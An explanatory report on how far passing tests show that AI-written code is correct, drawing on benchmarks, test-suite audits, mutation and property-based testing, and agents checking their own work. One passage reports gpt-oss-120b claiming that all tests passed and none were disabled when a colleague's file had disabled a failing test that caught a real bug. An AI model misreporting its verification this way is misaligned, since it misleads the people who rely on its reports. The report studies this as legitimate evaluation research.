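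Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repetition with 2026 models. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, based on 36 projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The developers wrote down in advance what a change would need before they would merge it, rather than reviewing the models' changes blind. An automated system applies these criteria using tests, other scripts and a language model's judgement. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Other changes receive a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability.

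In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The same models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria. Snorkel AI, a company that builds AI benchmarks, reports a best result of 34.7% on Senior SWE-bench, which requires both correct code and what the company calls senior-level taste.

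None of these figures is directly comparable with METR's. Maintainers might merge more than 45.5% of the changes behind a FrontierCode score of 45.5%, because a mergeable change can lose points for style. Changes that don't work also lower the score, so it can't show how often a maintainer would reject code that passes its tests. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. The results make it likely that a gap remains between passing tests and being ready to merge, but they don't show how large it is now.

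### Tests that are too strict or too weak

METR's study mostly concerns defects that tests miss. Tests can also reject correct code, and OpenAI found many cases of both problems when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to be harder and more realistic than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so it became important to know whether the models' errors caused the remaining failures.

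OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the project examined each task several times, and a researcher then made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, reading the problem statement, tests and reference solution before the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

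From these results OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, mainly in four ways:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Reject correct code that differs from the original solution in some unstated detail |
| Underspecified prompt | Leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer |
| Low-coverage tests | Pass code that provides only part of the requested feature |
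| Misleading prompt | Points towards the wrong behaviour, or contradicts the tests |

OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July, five months after making it. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the company didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the audit or recalculate scores without the broken tasks. The 30% may also be too low, because OpenAI reviewed only the flagged tasks in depth and would have missed any faults in the other 445.

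The human reviewers and the agents differed most over weak tests. The humans named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. A weak test is probably harder to notice than a strict one because it produces no failure to investigate. An agent asked to check whether a team's tests are good enough may therefore miss weak ones.

OpenAI's earlier audit, of SWE-bench Verified, found clear examples of false alarms. One task was to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type annotations. The tests imported `get_annotation`, a function from the original programmer's solution. The task description never mentioned that name, so correct solutions without a function of that name failed before the tests could check their behaviour. In another task, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that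 had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

That audit found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

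These false alarms matter for METR's calculations, which assume that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. METR checked this for 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one. OpenAI's larger audit suggests that the problem is more common, at least among difficult tasks. The audit doesn't undermine METR's finding about changes that pass, since the maintainers reviewed those directly.

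The same causes exist outside benchmarks. Programmers usually write tests for their own solution, and OpenAI points out that such tests may check the details of that solution instead of accepting any code that works. In daily development this does little harm until someone replaces the code. If a coding agent's new code then fails one of these tests, the agent may change a good design to match the old one, or a reviewer may send back a correct change.

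More detailed tests can catch more defects, but they can also reject correct code over things that don't matter. Lu and colleagues describe a way to check for both problems. Whoever writes a FrontierCode task first tries to pass the tests with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. They then write a correct solution that works differently from the original and check that it passes too. For the digit-shifting function, the version that always reverses the digits would pass the two opening tests, which shows that they are too weak. A correct version that moved one digit at a time should also pass. If it failed because the tests required a particular helper function, the tests would be too strict. Doing this for every test would take too long, but it makes sense for tests that a team relies on heavily.

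### How to read a green run

A passing test run is evidence that the program gives the expected results for the tested inputs in the CI environment. If the new tests fail on the old code, that is also evidence that the change has an effect in those cases. Passing regression tests make it less likely that the change broke an existing feature, if that feature has a test. How much less likely depends on how many faults the tests would catch, which teams can estimate from coverage and mutation scores.

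All of this assumes that the tests ran. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which a scripted colleague adds a configuration file that turns off a failing test, so the results change from 12 passes and 1 failure to 12 passes and no failures. The file appeared in the directory listings of gpt-oss-120b, the model working on the release, but the model never opened it. It reported that all the tests had passed and that none had been disabled, although the disabled test had detected a real bug. Comparing the number of tests with the number in the previous run would have shown that one was missing.

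Poor design often gets through because ordinary tests check what a program does, not how its code is organised. One FrontierCode task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that a C++ program should use for all its warnings. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. Ordinary tests also miss poor readability, since confusing code can return correct answers for years before someone has to modify it.

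Tests can measure speed, but most only check the answer, which is the same whether it takes a millisecond or a minute. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 merged fixes for slow code and found that 18 met its standard for a real improvement. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

Tests often miss security faults because they tend to follow what legitimate users do. In the earlier example of a missing permission check, every test in which customers open their own invoices would pass. To find the fault, someone would have to write a test in which one customer tries to open another customer's invoice.

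Unstated requirements are harder still, because the person writing the tests may not have thought of them either. In an example from Cognition, a bug report mentions one part of a program, but a similar part has the same bug. An agent can fix the reported part and pass a test for it without fixing the other. Sometimes the request itself is the problem. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) discusses Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine that had 500 changes waiting for review by mid-October. Lamb still sees many AI-written changes that are technically correct but solve the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Such changes would pass tests based on the same mistaken idea.

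## Measuring how much a test suite would catch

A passing run means little if the tests would also pass on faulty code, so a team should examine its tests before relying on them. It starts with the checks that take the least effort, confirming that the new tests fail on the old code and then measuring coverage to find code that no test runs. Next, it plants small faults in the code under test and counts how many the tests detect. For each undetected fault, somebody decides whether a test is missing, the fault doesn't change what the code does, or the code was already wrong. Where the code should obey a general rule, the team can also write a test for that rule and let a tool generate the inputs.

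### Coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at decision points, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`, that the tests trigger at least once.

Together, the two tests of the digit-shifting function run every line, and the `if` condition is false in one and true in the other. They reach 100% on both measures but miss the fault. Coverage tools record that the comparison ran, but not whether any test tried the one shift at which `>=` and `>` give different results. Coverage also doesn't depend on the expected answers, so two tests that made the same calls without checking the results would score 100% too.

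Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests can't detect a fault in a line they never run. High coverage is harder to interpret, partly because larger test suites tend to both cover more code and catch more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that the correlation between coverage and fault detection was moderate to high before they controlled for suite size, and low to moderate after. Most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests, according to a 2021 summary by It Will Never Work in Theory. The study covered 31,000 suites for five Java systems, according to *Silent Success* (2026). Inozemtseva and Holmes advised against using coverage as a quality target.

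That study used planted faults to measure detection. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reviews research on real defects, where the results are mixed. One study of 100 open-source Java projects found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. The comparison is crude because popular projects attract more bug reports however good their tests are. Another study looked at two large systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one and a strong correlation in the other. In a third, the detection rate rose significantly only once coverage was high.

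Line coverage often can't separate good AI-written test suites from bad ones, because nearly all of them score close to 100%. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and the share of planted faults detected, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Suites with more tests did slightly worse, so asking an agent for more tests won't necessarily help.

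One alternative is to measure how much of the written request the tests exercise. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) used language models to compute this "prompt coverage" for short programming exercises. For sets of three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full raised the chance of detecting a fault by 15 or 39 percentage points on one collection of exercises, depending on the model, and by 7 or 9 points on another. The benefit shrank as the number of tests grew. The measure could expose a requirement that the code ignores, which code coverage can't do. It might not help with the digit-shifting function, because each part of that request already has a test.

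### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures detection directly. The tests must first pass on the original program. A tool then makes a copy with one small change, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. If any test fails, the tests have detected, or "killed", the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived. The tool then repeats the process with a different change in a fresh copy.

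These are five possible mutants of the digit-shifting function, with the answers they give in the two tests. Both tests expect 21.

| Change to the code | 12 shifted by 1 | 12 shifted by 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | 21 | 21 | Survives |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 21 | 21 | Survives |
| `digits[::-1]` becomes `digits` | 21 | 12 | Detected |
| `len(digits) - shift` becomes `len(digits) + shift` | 12 | 21 | Detected |
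| `digits[cut:] + digits[:cut]` becomes `digits[:cut] + digits[cut:]` | 12 | 21 | Detected |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original:

mutation score = detected mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

All five mutants behave differently from the original on some input, so all five count and the score is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, even though the tests have 100% coverage.

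The mutant with `<` survives even though it flips the condition. It reverses the digits for small shifts and rotates them for large ones, but reversing and rotating a two-digit number often give the same answer. A test that shifts 123 by 1 and expects 312 would detect it, because the mutant returns 321.

The mutant with `>` is the correct program. Its survival shows that the tests can't tell the faulty function from the correct one, because they never try a shift equal to the number of digits. A programmer who goes back to the request to find the expected answer will write a test that expects 12 when 12 is shifted by 2. That test fails on the current code and exposes the fault. If the programmer instead assumes that the current code is right, the test will expect 21, so it will pass and detect the mutant. Together with the test on 123, it brings the mutation score to 100%, but the test suite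 now requires the wrong answer.

Some mutants, which testers call equivalent, can never be detected. For example, a function that returns the larger of two numbers gives the same answer whether it compares them with `>` or `>=`, because it can return either number when they are equal. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, for much the same reason that no analyser can be both sound and complete, so people have to judge some survivors themselves or accept a score that is slightly too low. Scores can also be too high because mutants aren't independent of one another, and a single easy test may detect a dozen mutants of the same expression. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) acknowledges this lack of independence as a limitation of its own results.

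The method is slow because each mutant needs another test run. For a suite that takes five minutes, 1,000 mutants would take about three and a half days on one machine. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the Python tool mutmut generated 96,790 mutants from agents' patches, and the main results cover 1,962 of them. Teams can save time by planting faults only in changed lines, running only the tests that reach each mutant, or taking a random sample. They can also test mutants in parallel, but each one then needs a separate working copy of the code so that the planted faults don't interfere (*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, 2026). The same paper describes this kind of testing as the likely bottleneck in a comprehensive test suite.

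Mutation scores compare AI-written and human-written tests more fairly than coverage does. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests covered 90.5% of lines and detected 75.2% of mutants, while human tests covered 73.0% and detected 56.6%. OpenAI's Codex detected 54.6% of mutants, slightly less than the humans, but it wrote only 58 tests compared with their 752. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) found Claude's tests and human tests broadly comparable under several methods, including mutation testing and a check of whether the tests would fail if past changes were undone.

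### Whether the scores predict real bugs

Mutation testing assumes that tests that detect small artificial faults will also detect many real ones. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked this for AI-written tests. They had 11 language models, two of them run in two modes, write tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a fix. A bug counted as detected if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

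When the models wrote tests from the fixed code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Mutation scores had the same correlation when they counted mutants in code that the tests never ran. Some tools exclude those mutants, and without them the correlation fell to 0.49 and was not statistically significant. These correlations are based on only 13 data points, one for each model and mode. When Zhao and colleagues compared different samples of a single model's tests, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. The scores may therefore help a team choose a model, but they are a poor guide to which of that model's tests will find bugs.

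The researchers also had the models write tests from the buggy code, which is closer to what an agent does when it tests a change that may contain a mistake. Coverage then correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison. For example, one method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even when Java stored them as different kinds of object. The buggy version returned false for such a pair. A model wrote a test requiring false when given the buggy version, and a test requiring true when given the fixed one. Both tests run the same method, but only the second is correct.

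Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for the buggy code, because mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the code before it is mutated. Any test that exposed the bug would fail at that stage and have to be left out, so the score would exclude the most valuable tests. A mutation score is therefore most useful for judging how well tests would catch bugs introduced by later changes to working code.

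### Writing tests from planted faults

Each surviving mutant suggests a test that somebody could write, and language models can write many of these tests. The system in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) repeatedly gave a model the surviving mutants, and its tests reached mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of short Java exercises. Meta has used a related method on its own products.

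*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH, which starts with a written description of a kind of fault. The trial used privacy faults that Meta had found during development. A language model plants a similar fault in a class, a unit of code that groups related functions, to create a faulty version called a mutant. If the existing tests still pass, the model judges whether the fault changes what the code does. If so, it writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Engineers review only the finished test and don't have to study the mutants.

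In late 2024 Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from products including WhatsApp and Instagram. ACH produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests didn't catch. It classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour and generated 571 tests from these. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, though they considered only 36% of those they rated relevant to privacy. Messenger's engineers accepted 90% and WhatsApp's 56%, so the acceptance rate probably depends on each team's habits as well as the quality of the tests.

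Nearly half of the tests, 277 of 571, added no line coverage. A team that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them, although each one detects a fault that no earlier test could. An older Meta tool that targets unexecuted lines produced tests for more of the classes than ACH did (32% against 5.3%) but detected fewer of the mutants (2.4% against 15%). The comparison favours ACH because ACH wrote its tests for those mutants, but it still shows that raising coverage leaves many faults undetected.

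Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent, meaning they behaved like the original code. In most of these, the model had added only a comment, sometimes one describing a bug it hadn't introduced. Once the system removed added comments and discarded identical copies, 95% of the mutants it labelled equivalent really were, and it caught 96% of all equivalent mutants.

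ACH's tests have to pass on the existing code, so they check that the code keeps doing what it does now, including its mistakes. ACH would produce the test that expects the digit-shifting function to return 21 when 12 is shifted by 2.

In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) look instead for tests that pass on the code before a change and fail after it. In the more successful version, a language model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the programmer meant to do, and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. The system adds each fault to the old code, and the model writes tests that detect them. The system then runs these tests on the real change. A failure means the change altered some behaviour, which the programmer may or may not have intended.

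This version produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of the changes it tested. A simpler version, which treated the change itself as the planted fault without trying to infer its purpose, did so for 4.0%. Filters based on rules and language models cut the number of failures people had to review by about 70%. Over six weeks, Becker and colleagues asked 41 engineers whether an altered behaviour was intentional. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers dismissed each of the other reports in a few minutes.

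One confirmed bug in five reports is a high rate of false alarms, but it is acceptable when a report takes minutes to check and half of the confirmed bugs are serious. Meta kept computing costs down by testing only changes that a separate model had flagged as risky, and by running the tests overnight on spare capacity. The method finds only regressions, because the tests must pass on the old code. If the digit-shifting function were new, there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

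### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks the program's output for one input against an expected answer. A property-based test checks a rule, or property, that should hold for a range of inputs, which a tool generates. Formally, for every valid input *x*, some condition *P* should hold between *x* and the program's output *f*(*x*). The tool can try only a sample of inputs, so passing the test doesn't prove that the property always holds. A proof would require a logical specification.

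One useful rule for the digit-shifting function is that shifting a number by as many places as it has digits gives the same number back. In Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, the test looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(min_value=0))
def test_full_turn(x):
    digits = str(x)
    assert circular_shift(x, len(digits)) == digits
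```

The `@given` line tells Hypothesis to generate whole numbers from zero upwards, and it tries 100 by default. Suppose the test first fails on 48213, where the faulty function returns 31284. Hypothesis then shrinks the failure by trying simpler numbers for as long as the test keeps failing. It should end up at 10, where the function returns 01. A programmer can see what is wrong much more easily from 10 than from 48213.

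The faulty function still passes for palindromes such as 121. Palindromes are rare among large numbers, so random large inputs will almost certainly include one that fails. But every one-digit number is a palindrome, so a test that generated only those would never find the fault.

The choice of rule also matters. However many numbers the tool tries, the faulty function satisfies the earlier rule that the result must contain the same digits as the input. The full-turn rule catches this fault, but a function that ignored the shift and always returned the original number would pass it. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a sorting function that loses some items but still satisfies the rule that the output must be in order. Catching the loss takes a second rule, that the output must contain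 the same items as the input.

Good rules take time to find, which is one reason property-based tests are less common than ordinary ones. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to find rules and test them. The agent read a Python module and its documentation, proposed rules the code should obey, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent assessed whether the code or the test was wrong, then either corrected the test or reported a bug.

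The agent filed 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 popular packages. Maaz and colleagues had a model rank the reports, set aside the lowest fifth, and reviewed a sample of 50 from the rest. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the highest score on a later ranking, 18 were real bugs. One bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. Another was in a function that should have split a collection into pieces but returned the first piece over and over. The agent found it by testing whether the pieces could be put back together.

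Computing cost about $10 per real bug, not counting the considerable human effort of sorting real bugs from false ones. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later phase of the project in which three experts reviewed each high-priority report, at an average of an hour per bug, before the team checked it again. Even then, only the maintainers could settle some cases. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar.

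Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on ten much larger programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the C compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of these bugs after the models' training data ended. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, while 68 awaited a response. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which specialised tools for testing compilers and databases often miss because they look mainly for crashes. Those tools reached more of the code in the compilers and PostgreSQL than the agent did, so the two approaches complement each other.

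A count of confirmed bugs doesn't show how many the agent missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and gave agents only the documentation as a guide to correct behaviour. The libraries' own tests passed with the bugs in place. When told to write property-based tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the bugs and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. The benchmark includes only bugs that such tests can catch in principle, so the share would be lower for bugs in general.

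Opus 4.8 found only 39.3% when it was told only to write a test that fails. It usually stopped after exposing one bug, although most of the libraries contained several. A team that wants an agent to test everything in the documentation should therefore say so in the instructions.

In a sample of cases where property-based tests missed a bug, the most common causes were that the agent had filtered out the relevant inputs or made the input range too narrow, at 31% each. Both could easily happen with the digit-shifting function. An agent might treat large shifts as a special case and exclude every shift at least as large as the number of digits, discarding the only inputs that fail. Reviewers of a property-based test should read its input generator as carefully as its rule.

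### Lavigne's proposal to verify code without reading it

In March 2026 the programmer Peter Lavigne proposed that strong enough automated checks could replace reading the code. Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes the opening of Lavigne's post of the same title. Lavigne defines review as reading code line by line, and verification as confirming that code is correct through review, machine-enforced constraints, or both. After an experiment, Lavigne concluded that AI-generated code always needs verification but doesn't always need review.

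The experiment used a simplified version of FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. The agent's code had to pass property-based tests and mutation testing, and it could have no side effects, such as altering a file. Each check covers a weakness of another. Property-based tests look for inputs that break the stated rules. Mutation testing reveals any part of the code that could change without breaking those rules, so that part might be doing something nobody asked for. Because the code can't have side effects, only its returned answer needs checking.

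For the digit-shifting function, checking the full-turn rule would expose the faulty code immediately. If nobody had thought of that rule, the surviving mutant with `>` would still draw attention to the boundary.

Many programmers on the technology forum Hacker News objected that FizzBuzz is too simple to prove much. Most commercial software has side effects, such as saving orders or sending messages, and its faults may depend on the timing of several programs running at once. Rules about such behaviour are much harder to state and test. Others objected to the amount of computing time mutation testing takes.

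The approach can work on real software. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a parser that breaks shell commands into parts for an AI assistant's approval system to examine. It has been in production for months, and Stannard rarely reviews its code. A parser suits the method unusually well because it turns text into a structure that tests can compare with the correct one. Stannard says most projects lack the properties that make this possible.

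Maintenance is a harder problem. Lavigne suggests treating AI-generated code like a compiler's output, which hardly anyone reads, so that its readability would no longer matter. But programmers change the source and recompile it instead of editing the compiler's output, whereas agents normally build on the existing code. One Hacker News commenter often sees agents write code that works but that the agents can't extend for long. The commenter cites Anthropic's attempt to have agents build a C compiler, where fixing one bug kept creating another despite thousands of good human-written tests. If that happens in a codebase nobody has read, people will have to start learning the code when it is already failing.

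Several commenters also asked who would write the tests. A person who writes the rules still has to understand the task in detail, though a few rules may be quicker to check than the code. If the agent writes them, it may repeat its misreading of "exceeds" and write a rule that a full turn must reverse the digits. The faulty function could then pass every property-based test, even if those tests detected every mutant.

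## When the coding agent writes or controls its own tests

If a coding agent misreads "exceeds" in the digit-shifting request, it can make the same mistake in both its code and its tests. A reviewer then sees new code and passing tests, including one for the exact boundary, but nothing that reveals the error.

An agent's own tests can also be too weak even when its code is right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) points out that an agent tests the behaviour it had in mind while writing the code. Other behaviour may be correct but untested, so a later change can break it unnoticed.

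### How faulty code affects the tests

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how fault detection suffers when code and tests share a mistake. They had five language models solve short programming exercises, kept the wrong solutions whose faults were hard to detect, and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. The models were fairly small, and even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults. Independence helps, but it isn't enough to make a test suite good.

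The earlier example of a Java method that compared two pieces of text showed the same effect in a single test. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.

Starting a new conversation hides the faulty code from the model but doesn't change the model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that solutions generated separately often had the same underlying fault, even when they failed on different inputs. A second check adds most when it misses different faults from the first. If two checks each miss 20% of faults, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent, but 20% when they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family miss nearly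 the same faults when they have no outside specification to work from.

### Twenty requests without a check

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied what happens when nobody checks an agent's work between requests. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, each rebuilding a stretch of real development from one of 140 open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests from the tests the developers had added, without access to the developers' code. Three models from different companies then had to agree that each request gave enough information to pass its tests.

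The agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code produced for the previous request. It can write and run its own tests, and it submits when it considers the work finished. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and everything built earlier. The agent never receives the results, and the next request follows whether or not the work was correct.

Ten agents attempted each chain eight times. On average, they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A chain counted as complete when the final code passed every hidden test.

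| Agent's model | Requests after which the hidden tests passed | Chains completed | Chains with no failure along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
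| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

Much of the fall from 95% to 51% can be explained by small chances of failure adding up over many requests. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 unrelated requests would complete all of them only 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). The agents completed about 39% of chains without any failure. In the other chains they completed, they made a mistake but repaired it by the end. The completion rates therefore don't show that one mistake leads to another.

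A separate experiment does. Cuadron and Gupta took the code from requests that an agent had wrongly submitted as finished and gave the agent the next request. They counted only failures of that request's own tests. Across five models, the failure rate was 18 percentage points higher than after a verified success. Part of the increase arose because difficult requests tend to follow one another, so for three models the researchers also tried the same requests on the developers' correct code:

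| Model | Next request fails on correct code | Next request fails after an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be. Whether a human or the agent had written the earlier code mattered much less. When that code had passed its hidden tests, agents did only about 1 point worse on their own code than on the developers'.

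In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the new feature passed all its tests and only tests of earlier behaviour failed. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are labels that change how a Python function behaves, to a library for building command-line programs. Two of them could each register a command on their own. The next request was to let programmers combine all three. The agent saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them. All 41 application tests it could see passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed because the decorators no longer worked alone.

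BOBA-Bench hides the first request's tests from the agent, which makes such mistakes more likely. Most teams would add those tests to the project, where the agent could run them. In a side experiment, leaving the earlier tests visible raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable data.

A second AI judge re-ran disputed cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 recorded failures, about one in six, to hidden benchmark tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. The completion rates are therefore probably somewhat too low. The comparison on the same requests is more reliable, because any faulty test applies to both sides.

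### What a green run adds

The agents ran a test command before 97% of the 55,487 submissions in Cuadron and Gupta's data. But submissions that followed a passing run still failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the submissions without one must have failed about 9% of the time.

Testing may still have helped the agents, because an agent that sees a failure while working can fix the code. The study didn't compare them with agents that couldn't run tests. But once an agent submits, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a passing test run about whether that submission is better than the agent's others.

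*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a different design. Its benchmark has 73 tasks in four programming languages, and in each task one feature grows over two to ten stages. The agent keeps the same conversation throughout, so it has a record of its earlier work. The ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but delivered a fully working feature only 28.5% of the time. In stages that followed a failed one, they overlooked the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. When they noticed it, they usually fixed it (34 times out of 50). Losing the conversation is therefore not the main reason agents miss their mistakes.

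Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task to separate the value of self-tests from the difficulty of the work. The hidden tests for new behaviour passed 52.9% of the time when an agent's last self-test passed, and 47.9% when it failed. The comparison covers 161 stages and doesn't adjust for differences between the agents or the code each had already written.

A red run can be a poor signal because the failing test may be unrelated to the change. Agents gave this explanation, or something like it, for 321 of the 367 stages that ended red. They were probably often right, since nearly half of the stages that ended red passed the hidden tests. Running the same test on the starting code would show whether the failure was already there, but agents had done this in only 23 of the 321 cases. A team can easily require this check.

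Whether the agents' own tests covered every requirement mattered more than whether those tests passed. On the same stages, agents whose tests addressed every requirement passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for agents whose tests addressed only some. Agents with complete coverage still often failed, because a test can address a requirement and expect the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where an agent's tests addressed every requirement and passed, but its code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that failed. In the other 26, the behaviour followed from the specifications or the existing code.

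### Asking another agent to review

A second agent may not catch the mistakes that an agent misses in its own code. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of their ten models 2,180 finished implementations to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same author. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they didn't know who had written the code. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

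As reviewers, the Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 77% of the wrong implementations and rejecting 8% of the correct ones.

The test was harder than everyday review in one respect, because every wrong implementation had already been submitted as finished, so the obvious faults were probably gone. But it was also easier because half of the implementations were wrong, while agents introduced a new failure in only about 9% of BOBA-Bench requests. At the 9% rate, only about one in five of Opus 5.5's rejections would point to a real fault.

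Using a reviewer from another company doesn't clearly solve the problem. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and only 37% to 52% of those written by other models, but they also rejected far more of the other models' correct code. They seem to accept their own code more readily, whether or not it is correct, so rejecting more of other models' wrong code isn't evidence that they review it more accurately.

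### One message from outside

Agents did better when they were told that something was wrong. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains, but whenever a request other than the last left a hidden test failing, they told the agent that verification had failed, without identifying the fault, and gave it one chance to make a repair. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model.

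A successful repair removed most of the risk to later work. In a related experiment with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after a failed one. But repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which an agent broke working behaviour.

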